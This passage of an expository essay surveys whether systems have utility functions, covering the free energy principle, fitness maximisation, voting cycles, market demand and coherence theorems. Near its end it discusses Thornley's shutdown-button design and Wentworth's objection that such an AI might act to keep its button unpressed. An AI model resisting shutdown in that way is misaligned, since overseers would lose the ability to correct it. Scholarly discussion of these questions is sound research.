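The density also leaves out the circulating part of the motion. Take two quantities with noise that adds variance to each at a rate of 2, and let

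dx = (−x − cy) dt + noise
dy = (cx − y) dt + noise

When c is 0, the average motion runs straight to the centre. When c is 10, it spirals, moving sideways ten times as fast as inwards, and when c is −10, it spirals in the opposite direction. The steady-state density has the same bell shape in all three cases, because the circulation only carries the system along lines of equal probability. The density therefore does not show which way the system is turning, or whether it is turning at all. This is a serious omission for living things, since Friston associates circulating flow with biological rhythms such as breathing.

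A more everyday objection is that people don't always prefer the states they spend the most time in. A prisoner may spend 23 hours a day in a cell while wanting to be almost anywhere else. The view also depends on a choice of timescale, because *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* requires a system to persist only over "some timescale of interest". A person's most probable condition is being alive and warm over a week but dead over a thousand years, so the choice changes which state they are said to prefer.

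### The technical critiques and the replies

Several researchers have questioned the mathematics behind the inference reading. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021) found that papers defined the Markov blanket in two different ways. Under one definition, the inside and outside affect each other only through the blanket. Under the other, they are statistically independent once the blanket's state is known. The paper constructed some systems that satisfy only the first definition and others that satisfy only the second.

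Two systems that can influence each other only through a boundary may still be statistically dependent given the boundary's current state. Suppose that smoke drifted from the street into a room an hour ago, and somebody has since shut the window. The street and the room can influence each other only through the window, but smoke in the room is still evidence of smoke in the street, even for someone who knows that the window is now shut.

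Some versions of the theory avoid this problem by ruling out circulating flow between most groups of states. Biehl and colleagues showed that the four groups can then form a chain, with external states linked to sensory states, sensory to active, and active to internal. In that case the sensory states don't directly affect the internal states, so it is doubtful whether they should be called sensory.

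Biehl and colleagues' other main target was the *free energy lemma*, which states that the system's internal and active states move as if descending a free energy based on beliefs that the internal states encode. They proved by counterexample that the original lemma is wrong when taken at face value. They also found a gap in the next step, which was supposed to show that the encoded beliefs are correct. It showed only that the error has zero gradient, which is also true of a constant, nonzero error. They left open whether others could repair the theory.

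Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied to an earlier version of the critique in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*. They conceded that early formulations had left out the condition that both definitions of the blanket must hold, with the statistical independence arising from the pattern of influence. They also narrowed the permitted flows, but allowed circulation between internal and active states so that sensory states could again affect internal ones directly. They answered that only the slope of the error matters, because adding a constant to a landscape doesn't change which way is downhill, but acknowledged that nothing guarantees the error is constant.

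This reply also weakened the claim. Friston and colleagues wrote that an observer can always read a system settling into a steady state as roughly performing approximate inference, but that they were not claiming the system minimises free energy. Even the inference reading holds only on average, over many occasions when the blanket is in the same state.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) mainly criticise the restriction to averages. They tested the theory's assumptions on the simplest systems that could satisfy them, with linear equations and weak connections between the parts. The required blanket and flows appeared only in a very narrow range of cases. In those cases, the exchange between inside and outside had a symmetry that they consider highly unusual for living things, whose senses and actions work differently.

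They also found that the theory wrongly equates the average rate of change with the rate of change of the average. Suppose trains pass through a station equally often in each direction. Their average velocity there is zero, but each train is moving, and where it goes next depends on where it came from. Similarly, averaging over every occasion on which the blanket is in a given state discards the history needed for a prediction. Aguilera and colleagues concluded that in their linear systems the slope of free energy gives no information about the path a particular system will take.

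In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accepted the results but denied that they undermine the theory. They agreed that the two kinds of average differ, blamed an unfortunate choice of notation in an earlier paper, and said that the theory doesn't need the averages to be equal. They added that the theory leaves open whether systems really minimise free energy or can merely be described that way. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2023), co-written by Friston and Millidge among others, likewise presents the free energy principle as a method for modelling systems that look as if they have beliefs. It compares the principle to that of stationary action, from which physicists derive equations of motion. Radomski and Dołęga (2024) examine this comparison critically in *Forced Friends*.

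These replies support little beyond the representation claim. If the theory leaves open whether anything in a system minimises free energy, it can't support the mechanism claim, and averages over many occasions are of limited use for predicting a single one. The critiques do less damage to the idea that the density is a preference, because a noisy system with a steady state has a log density whether or not it has a blanket. But without the blanket and the beliefs, that idea is just the attractor view with noise added.

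### Convection cells, the weather and people

A pan of convecting liquid keeps to a pattern of circulating cells, which Millidge and colleagues list as an example of a non-equilibrium steady state. If a system prefers any state it keeps to, then the liquid prefers this pattern.

García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, makes a similar charge against theories descended from *autopoiesis*, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's theory that living things are networks of processes that produce their own components. Maturana and Varela at first held that purposes belong only to an observer's description, but Varela later decided that life has purposes of its own. García-Valdecasas objects that some non-living chemical reactions also sustain themselves by producing what they need, and nobody thinks they have purposes. Chemical reactions outside living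 things are not correct or incorrect, whereas an injured organ can malfunction. He argues that a real goal requires an individual that benefits from reaching it.

He also argues that self-organising systems work against their own survival, because they follow a principle of *maximum entropy production*, using up differences in temperature or concentration as fast as they can. Suppose a hot stone heats the pan instead of a flame. The convection cells carry heat away faster than still liquid would, which cools the stone until the cells stop. An observer who looked at the steady pattern would say that the liquid prefers to keep its cells, but one who looked at the heat flow could say that its goal is to even out the temperature, which would eliminate them.

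Maximum entropy production is a bolder attribution than a preference read from the density, because it could turn out to be false. Physicists can calculate how much entropy different patterns of flow would produce, and a pan that settled into a pattern producing entropy more slowly would be evidence against it. It is also a much stronger claim than the second law of thermodynamics, which doesn't require entropy to rise as fast as possible. (*On Bayesian Mechanics* instead uses "maximum entropy" for a rule that selects the most spread-out probability distribution that fits what one knows.) Even if the principle were true, fast entropy production would be an odd goal for an organism, whose survival depends on not using up everything that sustains it. García-Valdecasas proposes that life began when several self-organising processes became linked so that each held back the others' tendency to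 run down.

Friston accepts that his theory covers non-living things, but he does not attribute goals to all of them. In *Carving teleology at its joints*, Beni and Friston (2024) distinguish kinds of goal-directedness by how far ahead a system's model reaches, and conclude that "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot". They argue that the weather and evolution can be described as minimising free energy, but only as processes that follow their course. An animal that plans also has a model of what would happen if it acted differently, and it selects actions by their expected results.

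Distinguishing planning from simple regulation is sensible, but it needs a careful test. In his monograph, Friston suggests measuring how long a system's starting state continues to affect it. A short time indicates simple regulation, and a long time indicates planning. By that measure alone, a slowly cooling planet might count as a planner. We can avoid this mistake by asking whether the system models the results of actions it doesn't take, but the answer depends on what is inside the system as well as the states it visits.

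The answer also undermines the original claim that a system prefers the states it is most often in. Beni and Friston describe goals as intended future states that may or may not come about. A climber may spend years trying to reach a summit and never get there. Being on the summit then has almost no probability in any record of the climber's states, so the log density ranks it near the bottom, although it is what the climber most wants. A planner's preferences must therefore come from the model that guides its actions. Beni and Friston say that evolution, like the weather, has no such model, but many biologists have argued that natural selection still maximises something.

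## Whether evolution, markets and groups maximise anything

If natural selection maximises anything, the usual candidate is *fitness*, roughly the number of surviving offspring an organism leaves. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch writes that biologists disagree about whether selection does maximise it. Ecologists routinely assume that it does, including in their textbooks. Most population geneticists, who study how gene frequencies change, doubt that anyone could justify the assumption.

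### The case for fitness

In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the *fundamental theorem of natural selection*. It states that the increase in a population's average fitness due to natural selection equals the genetic variance in fitness, a measure of how much inherited fitness varies across the population. Since a variance is never negative, selection seems never to lower average fitness.

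The simplest case is a population of organisms that copy themselves, where each type always leaves the same number of offspring. If half of the organisms leave 1 offspring and half leave 3, the average is 2 and the variance is 1. In the next generation, three-quarters are of the type that leaves 3, and the average is 2.5. When generations don't overlap, the increase equals the variance divided by the average, which here is 1/2. The average keeps rising until almost the whole population is of the type that leaves 3.

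The biologist Alan Grafen's *formal Darwinism* project, which concerns individuals instead of averages, aimed to justify ecologists' habit of treating an organism as if it were choosing the best available strategy. Grafen proved four links between selection and such a choice. If every individual already has the best available trait, selection changes nothing and no variant could spread. If all are equally far from the best, nothing changes yet, but a better variant would spread if it appeared. If individuals differ in fitness, each gene's frequency changes according to how strongly the gene is associated with fitness. And if no possible variant could spread, every individual already has the best available trait. The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that genes have a fair chance of being passed on, and that an individual's fitness doesn't depend on how common each trait is.

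### Selection in a prisoner's dilemma

That last assumption matters a great deal. Suppose that members of a population meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each, and two defectors have 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 5 offspring and the cooperator has none. Offspring behave as their parent did.

If a fraction x of the population cooperates, the average payoffs are

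cooperators: 3x
defectors: 5x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 4x
everyone: 1 + 3x − x²

Defectors are ahead by 1 + x, which is always positive, so selection favours them in every generation. As x falls from nearly 1 towards 0, the population's average falls from 3 to 1 without ever rising.

Fisher's theorem still holds here, but only for part of the change in average payoff. When x is one half, cooperators get 1.5, defectors get 3 and the average is 2.25. In the next generation only a third cooperate. If the payoffs had stayed at 1.5 and 3, the average would have risen to 2.5, and this increase of 0.25 is exactly the variance in payoffs divided by the original average. But because cooperators are now rarer, both types do worse and the average drops to 1.89. George Price, who worked out this interpretation of the theorem in 1972, was disappointed by how limited the theorem was.

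In *The purpose of adaptation* (2017), the biologist Andy Gardner says he thinks the partial result is the important one. He attributes the increase to natural selection and the larger loss to a worsening social environment. He also questions why the total matters, since evolution moves away from a population of cooperators even though it is fitter. An observer who assumes that each individual acts to increase its own fitness correctly predicts that defection will spread, while one who assumes that selection works for the good of the species wrongly predicts that cooperation will.

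Gardner is right about the prediction, but his division of the causes is doubtful. The social environment got worse because selection replaced cooperators with defectors. Birch objects more generally that selection often changes genes' effects by changing how common the genes are, so the part of the change that Fisher isolated is not the whole effect of selection. Selection would arguably raise average fitness if the mix of types stayed constant, but it works by changing that mix.

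### Averages and individuals

In *Fitness Maximization*, Birch (2017) distinguishes four claims that "selection maximises fitness" could express, and argues that none entails another. The first is that a population comes to rest only where its average fitness is highest, and the second is that selection always raises its average fitness. The third is that a population comes to rest only where every individual has the best trait available to it, and the fourth is that selection always moves the population towards such a point.

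In the prisoner's dilemma, individuals can maximise their own payoffs without maximising the average. When everybody defects, the average payoff is at its lowest, but each individual is doing the best it can given what the others do, because a lone cooperator would get 0 instead of 1. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* recommends understanding fitness maximisation in this way, by comparing a rare mutant with the established strategy. The function being maximised then depends on which strategy is established in the population.

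Sickle-cell anaemia shows the reverse. A person with two copies of the sickle gene has the disease, while a person with one copy has some protection against malaria. With invented fitnesses of 0.9 for people with no copies, 1 for one copy and 0.2 for two, a randomly mating population settles where one in nine copies of the gene is the sickle version. Its average fitness is then 0.911, the highest that a randomly mating population can reach with these two versions of the gene, but only about 20% of people have the best combination. A population in which everybody had one sickle copy would satisfy Grafen's condition that everyone is doing the best they can, but it would not stay that way, because a quarter of the children would have no copies and another quarter would have two.

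Grafen knows of such cases and calls them exceptional. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, reply that his links between selection and optimality would still hold in a world where such cases were everywhere. Ecologists also assume that good variants are available and that inheritance doesn't stop them from spreading, but the links support neither assumption. Any justification ecologists have for assuming that organisms maximise fitness comes from the successful predictions this assumption has produced.

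The biologist Peter Hammerstein has suggested that genetic obstacles are temporary. He compares evolution to a streetcar that makes several stops before its last one. A mutation might protect against malaria without causing anaemia, and the population would then evolve further. Birch accepts that this could happen, but whether it does depends on how often useful mutations occur and how long the environment stays the same.

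Family ties complicate the choice of function. Selection can favour the behaviour of an insect worker who leaves no offspring, because she raises relatives who share her genes. Biologists therefore often use *inclusive fitness*, which starts with an individual's own reproductive success, removes the effects of others' behaviour on it, and adds the effects of her behaviour on others' reproductive success, weighted by their relatedness to her. If she gives up 1 offspring so that a sister with a relatedness of one half can have 3 more, her inclusive fitness rises by 0.5. Unlike the half-point charge in the thermostat example, relatedness can be measured without first looking at the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

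Inclusive fitness requires a way to credit each offspring to an individual's actions. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, explains that this works only if the effects of different individuals are additive. If two workers together drive off a wasp that neither could drive off alone, there is no clear way to divide credit for the surviving larvae between them. He considers the additivity assumption approximately true under a particular kind of weak selection.

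### What selection favours and what organisms pursue

Even if selection maximised fitness, the organisms it produced might pursue something else. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides wrote that organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation-executer does what helped its ancestors to reproduce, whether or not this helps now.

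LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* argues that if human taste maximised fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. They don't, because human taste evolved where calories were scarce. A utility function that rewards sugar and fat would therefore predict what a well-fed person will order better than one that counts descendants.

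Fitness can explain why a taste for certain foods evolved, while the taste explains what a person eats. These explanations are compatible, but a utility function attributed to the person has to fit their present behaviour. Couples who use contraception to enjoy sex without having children also show that people's goals can differ from maximising fitness. What selection favoured is evidence about an organism's goals, but that evidence becomes weaker as the environment changes.

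### A group of voters

A group may lack a utility function even when each of its members has one. For example, three voters might rank options A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. The first and third voters prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, which no utility function can represent. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

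A utility function for the group would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A, which is impossible. The order of voting decides the result instead. If the voters compare A with B first and then put the winner against C, they choose C. If they start with B and C, they choose A. An observer who saw only the final choice might credit the group with a preference that really came from whoever wrote the agenda. (A group that acted on all three majorities would also be open to a money pump, paying for a series of trades that brought it back to its starting point.)

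A points system avoids the cycle but doesn't provide the missing function. With 2 points for a first choice and 1 for a second, each option gets 3 points, so A and B are tied. If C withdraws and each voter gives 1 point to whichever of A and B they prefer, A beats B by 2 to 1. The group's ranking of A and B has changed, even though no voter's has.

### Market demand

The same thing can happen to buyers in a market. An orchard owner has 35 apples and likes to eat 3 apples with each loaf of bread. A baker has 35 loaves and likes 3 loaves with each apple. Each wants as many complete sets as possible, so each has a simple utility function.

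When an apple costs 2 coins and a loaf costs 1, the orchard owner's apples are worth 70 coins. Her set of 3 apples and 1 loaf costs 7, so she wants 10 sets, or 30 apples and 10 loaves. The baker's loaves are worth 35 coins and his set of 1 apple and 3 loaves costs 5, so he wants 7 sets, or 7 apples and 21 loaves. Together they want 37 apples and 31 loaves. If the prices are swapped, they want 31 apples and 37 loaves.

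| Prices | Apples wanted | Loaves wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Apple 2, loaf 1 | 37 | 31 |
| Apple 1, loaf 2 | 31 | 37 |

The basket the pair want costs 105 coins at each set of prices. At the first prices, they could have bought the second basket for 99, and at the second prices, they could have bought the first for 99. A single shopper who always preferred more food to less would not choose the first basket when the second was cheaper and then the second when the first was cheaper. No such shopper's utility function fits this market, although both people in it are maximisers.

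This happens because prices change incomes as well as costs. A higher apple price makes the orchard owner richer, and she is the one who likes apples. At equal prices, the pair want exactly the 35 apples and 35 loaves that exist. If the price of apples rises above that of loaves, they want more apples than there are. A market that responded to shortages by raising prices would then move further and further from balance.

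In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that the rationality of individuals implies little about their total *excess demand*, the amount of each good that people want minus the amount available. In an economy of utility maximisers who trade what they own, total excess demand can follow any pattern that meets three conditions, at least while no price is close to zero. It must change without jumps as prices change, it must stay the same if all prices double, and the value of the shortages must equal the value of the surpluses. A single shopper's demand has to obey much stricter rules, which is why economists can sometimes work back from it to a utility function. The theorem shows only that a suitable mix of tastes and possessions could produce any such pattern, so demand in real markets may usually be more regular.

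### When there is one function to climb

Economists and biologists know of special cases in which a single function describes a whole group. If everybody in a market would spend an extra coin in the same way, shifting income between them doesn't change total purchases, and the market buys as one shopper would. If voters are choosing a tax rate and each likes a rate less the further it is from their favourite, majority preferences never form a cycle.

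In a *potential game*, one function, called the potential, tracks every player's incentives. Whenever one player changes strategy and the others stay put, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. If the players improve their own payoffs one at a time, and there are finitely many outcomes, they must eventually stop. The two-player prisoner's dilemma is a potential game:

| Outcome | Total payoff | Potential |
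|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 0 |
| One defects | 5 | 2 |
| Both defect | 2 | 3 |

The first player to defect gains 2 and the second gains 1, and the potential rises by the same amount each time. The pair therefore climb a function that an observer could have calculated from the payoffs before either player moved, but their joint welfare falls as they climb it. Rock-paper-scissors has no potential because the winning replies form a cycle. Birch points out that some evolving populations behave like this, with one gene replacing another in turn and no lasting improvement.

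Natural selection reliably raises average fitness in models with a single gene, random mating, differences only in survival, and no frequency dependence (a type's fitness doesn't depend on how common it is). The last condition alone isn't enough. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran built a two-gene model in which average fitness falls even though each genetic combination has a fixed fitness. This can happen because sexual reproduction breaks up combinations, so parents who do well because of a particular one may not pass it on.

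Even where selection increases a single function, which function it increases can depend on what limits the population. *The Importance of Population Growth and Regulation in Human Life History Evolution* reviews how this function changes with the form of regulation. For example, one type might have 2 offspring at age one and then die, while another has 3 at age two and then dies. With unlimited room, one founder of the first type has 4 living descendants after two years and one founder of the second has 3, so the faster type takes over. If crowding instead kills the same share of both types' newborns until the population stops growing, the slower type wins because it has more offspring over its lifetime.

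Fitness reaches a maximum only under special conditions, so Birch suggests treating an organism near a maximum as evidence that its ancestors lived under such conditions. Biologists can then test whether they did.

### The dispute over markets as optimisers

Contributors to the forum discussion *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?* disagreed about whether markets belong with evolution and intelligence as a third kind of optimisation process. One argued that a market is not a special case of evolution, because evolution needs things that copy themselves and a market needs agents that trade. The same contributor was still willing to call markets optimisers because, under idealised assumptions, trade leads to an outcome in which nobody could gain without somebody else losing, even though no single trader aims at it.

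However, many different results have this property, including some in which one person owns nearly everything. Economists can usually describe a market's result as the maximum of a weighted sum of the traders' utilities, but they have to work out the weights from the result. The weighted sum is therefore a post hoc utility function, and its weights would have been different if property had been divided differently at the start.

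Another contributor objected to inferring goals from trends. If a country's output grows every year, an observer may call output the country's objective, but the growth doesn't show that the country is optimising it. A third conceded that biologists do something similar when they count survivors to find out what was fit, but argued that they avoid circular reasoning by using the fitness of earlier generations to predict that of the present one.

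The same contributor refused to count water flowing downhill because water, like Flint's ball in the valley, lacks retargetability. Evolution has it, since the same mechanism sends a population in a new direction when the environment changes. A market would also pass this test, because producers make different things when buyers' tastes change. But the orchard owner and the baker would pass it too, even though there is no single shopper whose preferences they carry out.

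## The view that competent agents must act as if they had a utility function

A group that acted on all three of the voters' majority preferences would pay for trades that brought it back to where it started. Some writers on AI generalise from cases like this. They argue that any agent without a utility function is liable to waste things it values, and that a sufficiently capable agent would stop the waste.

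### The argument from waste

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, claimed that an agent is open to losing resources for no benefit unless it behaves as if it maximises expected utility. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky are the main sources of an argument with two premises:

1. If no observer could represent an agent as maximising expected utility, the agent is liable to follow a *dominated strategy*. This is a strategy that leaves it worse off in some way it cares about, and better off in none, than another strategy it could have followed.
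2. A sufficiently capable agent will not follow dominated strategies.

It follows that an observer could represent any sufficiently capable agent as an expected utility maximiser.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, supported the second premise by comparing AI with markets and evolution. In both, irrational behaviour is a disadvantage only where a rival is already exploiting it. An AI that could examine and rewrite its own design would have a reason to remove every exploitable weakness, including those nobody had found yet, as long as the repair did not take too many resources.

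The conclusion is only that a competent agent's choices can be represented by a utility function. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) illustrates this with a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants to save as many lives as he can on a fixed budget. If he spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could save more lives by moving the money. If no such move would help, an observer can describe his choices, at least roughly, by a single price per life. Robert need not have any price in mind. If he accepts everything that costs less than $500,000 a life and refuses everything above $600,000, and nothing on offer falls in between, $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well.

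Omohundro went further and predicted that a self-improving AI would make its utility function explicit so that its future versions would keep serving its present goals. This is a claim about the AI's internal mechanism, which the argument from waste does not establish.

### A money pump

Suppose a collector prefers landscapes to portraits, portraits to still lifes, and still lifes to landscapes, and will pay £10 to exchange any painting for one he prefers. He starts with a landscape and £100. A dealer gives him a still life for the landscape and £10, then a portrait for the still life and £10, then the original landscape for the portrait and £10. The collector now has the painting he started with and £70. After two more rounds he has the landscape and £10.

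Philosophers call this a *money pump*. No utility function fits the collector, because his preferences form a cycle like the voters'. In Yudkowsky's version, which uses pizza toppings, one of the three swaps costs a penny and the other two are free. Any loss without a gain, even a penny, makes the strategy dominated.

This simple pump works only on a collector who doesn't look ahead. Suppose he knows about all three offers from the start, and that refusing any of them ends the trading. He can tell that he would accept the third, so accepting the second would leave him with the landscape and £70. He would rather have the still life and £90, which he can keep by refusing the second offer. So he accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and goes home £10 poorer with a painting he likes better than the one he brought. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has devised more elaborate series of offers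 that also exploit agents who plan ahead.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The theorem that people most often cite for the first premise is von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which lies behind the earlier method of measuring utilities with holiday lotteries. It concerns an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
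- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, it likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, then some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam is better than Bangkok, and some other lottery between them is worse.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, it also prefers a 30% chance of Cardiff to a 30% chance of Bangkok, provided that the other 70% brings the same thing in both cases.

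Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function gives the preferred option the higher expected utility in every comparison. That function is unique up to scale and shift.

Independence is the axiom that people most famously violate. The French economist Maurice Allais offered a choice between £1 million for certain (in today's retellings) and a gamble with a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. But when the choice is between an 11% chance of £1 million and a 10% chance of £5 million, many of the same people go for the £5 million. Let nothing have utility 0, £1 million utility 1, and £5 million utility v. The first choice requires

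1 > 0.1v + 0.89, so 0.11 > 0.1v

and the second requires

0.1v > 0.11

No value of v satisfies both.

People who choose this way violate an axiom, but they haven't yet lost anything. The theorem is not about losses, dealers or dominated strategies. Deriving the first premise from it requires a separate argument that violating each axiom exposes an agent to loss.

### Thornley's objection

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem establishes the first premise. *Let's look for coherence theorems* recounts that he reviewed the results people had cited and found that none proved it. Leonard Savage's theorem resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's but also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. *Dutch book* arguments involve sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The *complete class theorem* connects dominated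 strategies with expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Even Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a reference page on the subject, presents the general result as something that "we might be able to prove".

Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose Nadia has to choose between a teaching job at £40,000 (A) and a job on a research ship (B), and she prefers neither. If she were indifferent, a small improvement to either job would make her prefer it. But when the school raises its offer to £41,000 (A+), she still has no preference between teaching and the ship, although she prefers A+ to A. Nadia has a *preferential gap* between A and B, so her preferences are incomplete.

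Someone could apparently exploit this gap. Nadia holds the offer of A+ and swaps it for B, since she doesn't prefer A+. Then she swaps B for A, since she doesn't prefer B. She is back in the teaching job she started with, at £1,000 less. Her preferences permitted these swaps without requiring them, whereas the collector preferred every painting he paid for. Thornley proposes that she never take an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Having turned down A+, she refuses A and stays with the ship. This never requires her to act against a preference, because she didn't prefer A to B.

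Nadia avoids the loss, yet no utility function over the three jobs represents her. She is willing to take B when she could have A+, so B would need a number at least as high as A+'s, and therefore higher than A's. But if she had started on the ship, without ever turning down A+, she would also be willing to take A instead of B, so A would need a number at least as high as B's. An observer could restore a utility function by including her past offers in the outcomes, but this requires the larger domain that made the thermostat's clicks so easy to accommodate.

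Gustafsson also gives a money pump for completeness, but it works only if Nadia makes both of those swaps. His pumps for the other axioms assume that preferences are complete, so an agent with incomplete preferences can resist them too.

### Replies to Thornley

A commenter on Thornley's essay answered with a short theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any situation to any other, and nobody can lead it through a cycle of moves on which it pays overall. Then if it would pay to go from X to Y and from Y to Z, it would not go from Z to X unless it were paid. This is a real theorem about avoiding loss, but Thornley replied that it rules out only cycles, which is much less than von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require, and that an agent with a price for every move already has complete preferences. The two largely agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier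 writers had made a serious mistake or had only left an assumption out of an informal summary.

*Let's look for coherence theorems* tries to state the missing theorem precisely, and then refutes it with a game. The player can either refuse to play and get 0, or name a whole number. She gets the bad outcome if her number matches a hidden one, and the good outcome otherwise. Refusing is not a dominated strategy, because whichever number she names might be the hidden one. But no expected utility maximiser would refuse. Suppose the good outcome is worth 1 and the bad one −1,000,000. Naming a number then has positive expected utility if its chance of being the hidden one is below 1 in 1,000,001. Since there are infinitely many whole numbers, some number must have a probability below that, however the player distributes her probabilities.

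This counterexample depends on an infinite supply of numbers. One reader objected that a player who refuses every favourable bet because she might lose is still doing something wrong. It is hard to say what she is doing wrong without assuming that she ought to weigh outcomes by their probabilities, which the theorem was supposed to prove. The post does not settle whether the theorem holds for games with a fixed maximum length.

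Other researchers have looked for narrower theorems. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, by the AI researcher John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2024), considers a world where every action has a predictable result and the agent cares only about the state at some final time. Coherence then limits which preferences can explain the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent ends up in the kitchen when it starts in the hall and in the garden when it starts on the stairs, although it could have reached either place from both. It cannot prefer either place to the other. But if its utility function covered whole journeys, both trips could be exactly what it wanted.

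### Invulnerable incomplete preferences

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) developed Thornley's policy into a general rule called *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. At each step, the agent may choose any plan it finds acceptable, unless that plan was strictly worse earlier on than another plan it now finds acceptable. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The proof covers uncertain outcomes and agents that predict their own later choices. It doesn't require fully transitive preferences, only the absence of cycles that contain a strict preference.

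Following the rule might gradually fill the gaps in an agent's preferences, which Petersen calls *trammelling*. After Nadia turns down A+ for the ship, she will refuse A, as if she preferred the ship to A. If many such choices left her acting on a complete ranking, her incomplete preferences would make no practical difference. Petersen argues that trammelling doesn't happen when the agent knows from the beginning which choices may arise. It can happen when options come as a surprise, but only up to a limit. Nadia's jobs fall into two groups, teaching jobs and ship jobs, and she can compare jobs within a group but not across groups. However many surprises she meets, she can still choose either the best teaching job or the best ship job.

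The question matters because Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to design an AI that lets people switch it off. The AI would have preferences among futures in which somebody presses its shutdown button, and among futures in which nobody does, but none between the two kinds. It would then have no reason to give anything up to influence the button. Wentworth objected, in an exchange below Petersen's article, that an agent following the rule picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. If that plan involves the button staying unpressed, the agent might work to keep it unpressed. He also imagined the agent as two subagents, each favouring one kind of future, that could gain by trading control of the button.

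Petersen replied that the plan an agent picks doesn't reveal a preference for it. A mule that can't compare hay with water has to walk towards one of them, and once it sets off we can predict where it will end up, but it may go the other way tomorrow. Petersen also pointed out that Thornley's design has further requirements meant to stop the agent from picking a plan that tampers with the button. Later in the exchange, the disagreement narrowed to whether the gaps in the agent's preferences would still show in its behaviour. The theorems refute the claim that avoiding dominated strategies requires complete preferences, but they don't show that the shutdown design would work.

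An agent that can't compare certain outcomes may still have to prefer one gamble to another. Suppose that a coin toss decides Nadia's job. Under one arrangement, heads brings A and tails brings B. Under another, heads brings B+, the ship job with a £1,000 bonus, and tails brings A+. Whichever way the coin lands, she can't compare the jobs that the two arrangements would give her. Yet the second arrangement gives her the same chances of better versions of the same jobs, so the principle of *stochastic dominance* requires her to prefer it. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) discuss this principle for agents like Nadia in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. To follow it, these agents need more definite preferences among gambles than comparing the jobs separately for heads and for tails would suggest.

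Some defenders of the original argument accept that agents can have incomplete preferences without doing worse as a result. They reply that for any such agent there could be an equally capable agent with complete preferences, and that the agent with complete preferences would often be simpler. This may be right, but it changes the argument from a claim about what capable agents must be like to a claim about which agents people or training methods are likely to produce.

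### Bales on whether AI will avoid exploitation

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales examines the argument as a way of predicting what AI systems with roughly human abilities would do. He rejects both premises as they stand but finds a weaker version of each more plausible.

His case against the first premise concerns continuity. (He suspects that the money pump for completeness works for his purpose of modelling behaviour, although he doesn't argue the point in detail.) Suppose an AI regards a certain disaster as infinitely bad. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of the disaster, and the same to avoid a 0.01% or one-in-a-billion chance. This violates continuity and may seem foolish, but each penny does reduce the risk. Bales concludes that nobody has a money pump for continuity. One could still adopt the axiom as a simplification, as modellers often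 do.

He argues against the second premise by weighing benefits against drawbacks. Being immune to money pumps protects an agent only if somebody knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and controls the goods involved. Even then, that person could turn to fraud, threats or better knowledge of the stock market, which work just as well on an agent with perfectly coherent preferences. Company boards face strong competition and still decide by majority vote, although their votes can run in circles like those of the three voters. Presumably the circles rarely harm them much, or majority voting has advantages that make up for the harm.

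Becoming fully coherent can take a lot of effort, which the agent then cannot use for learning about markets or detecting fraud. Working out the best action also becomes impossible if the agent describes the world in much detail, since 300 yes-or-no facts can distinguish more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. An agent can use a coarser description or approximate the calculation, but then it only approximates a maximiser.

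Another problem arises if an AI with inconsistent preferences designs its successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make the successor consistent, it has to drop one of these preferences. If it replaces the last with a preference for A over C, the successor will pay to exchange C for A, which the designer considers a change for the worse. This weakens Omohundro's suggestion that a self-improving AI would want to remove all its irrationalities. *AI prediction case study 5* had already objected that the expected utility theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximiser.

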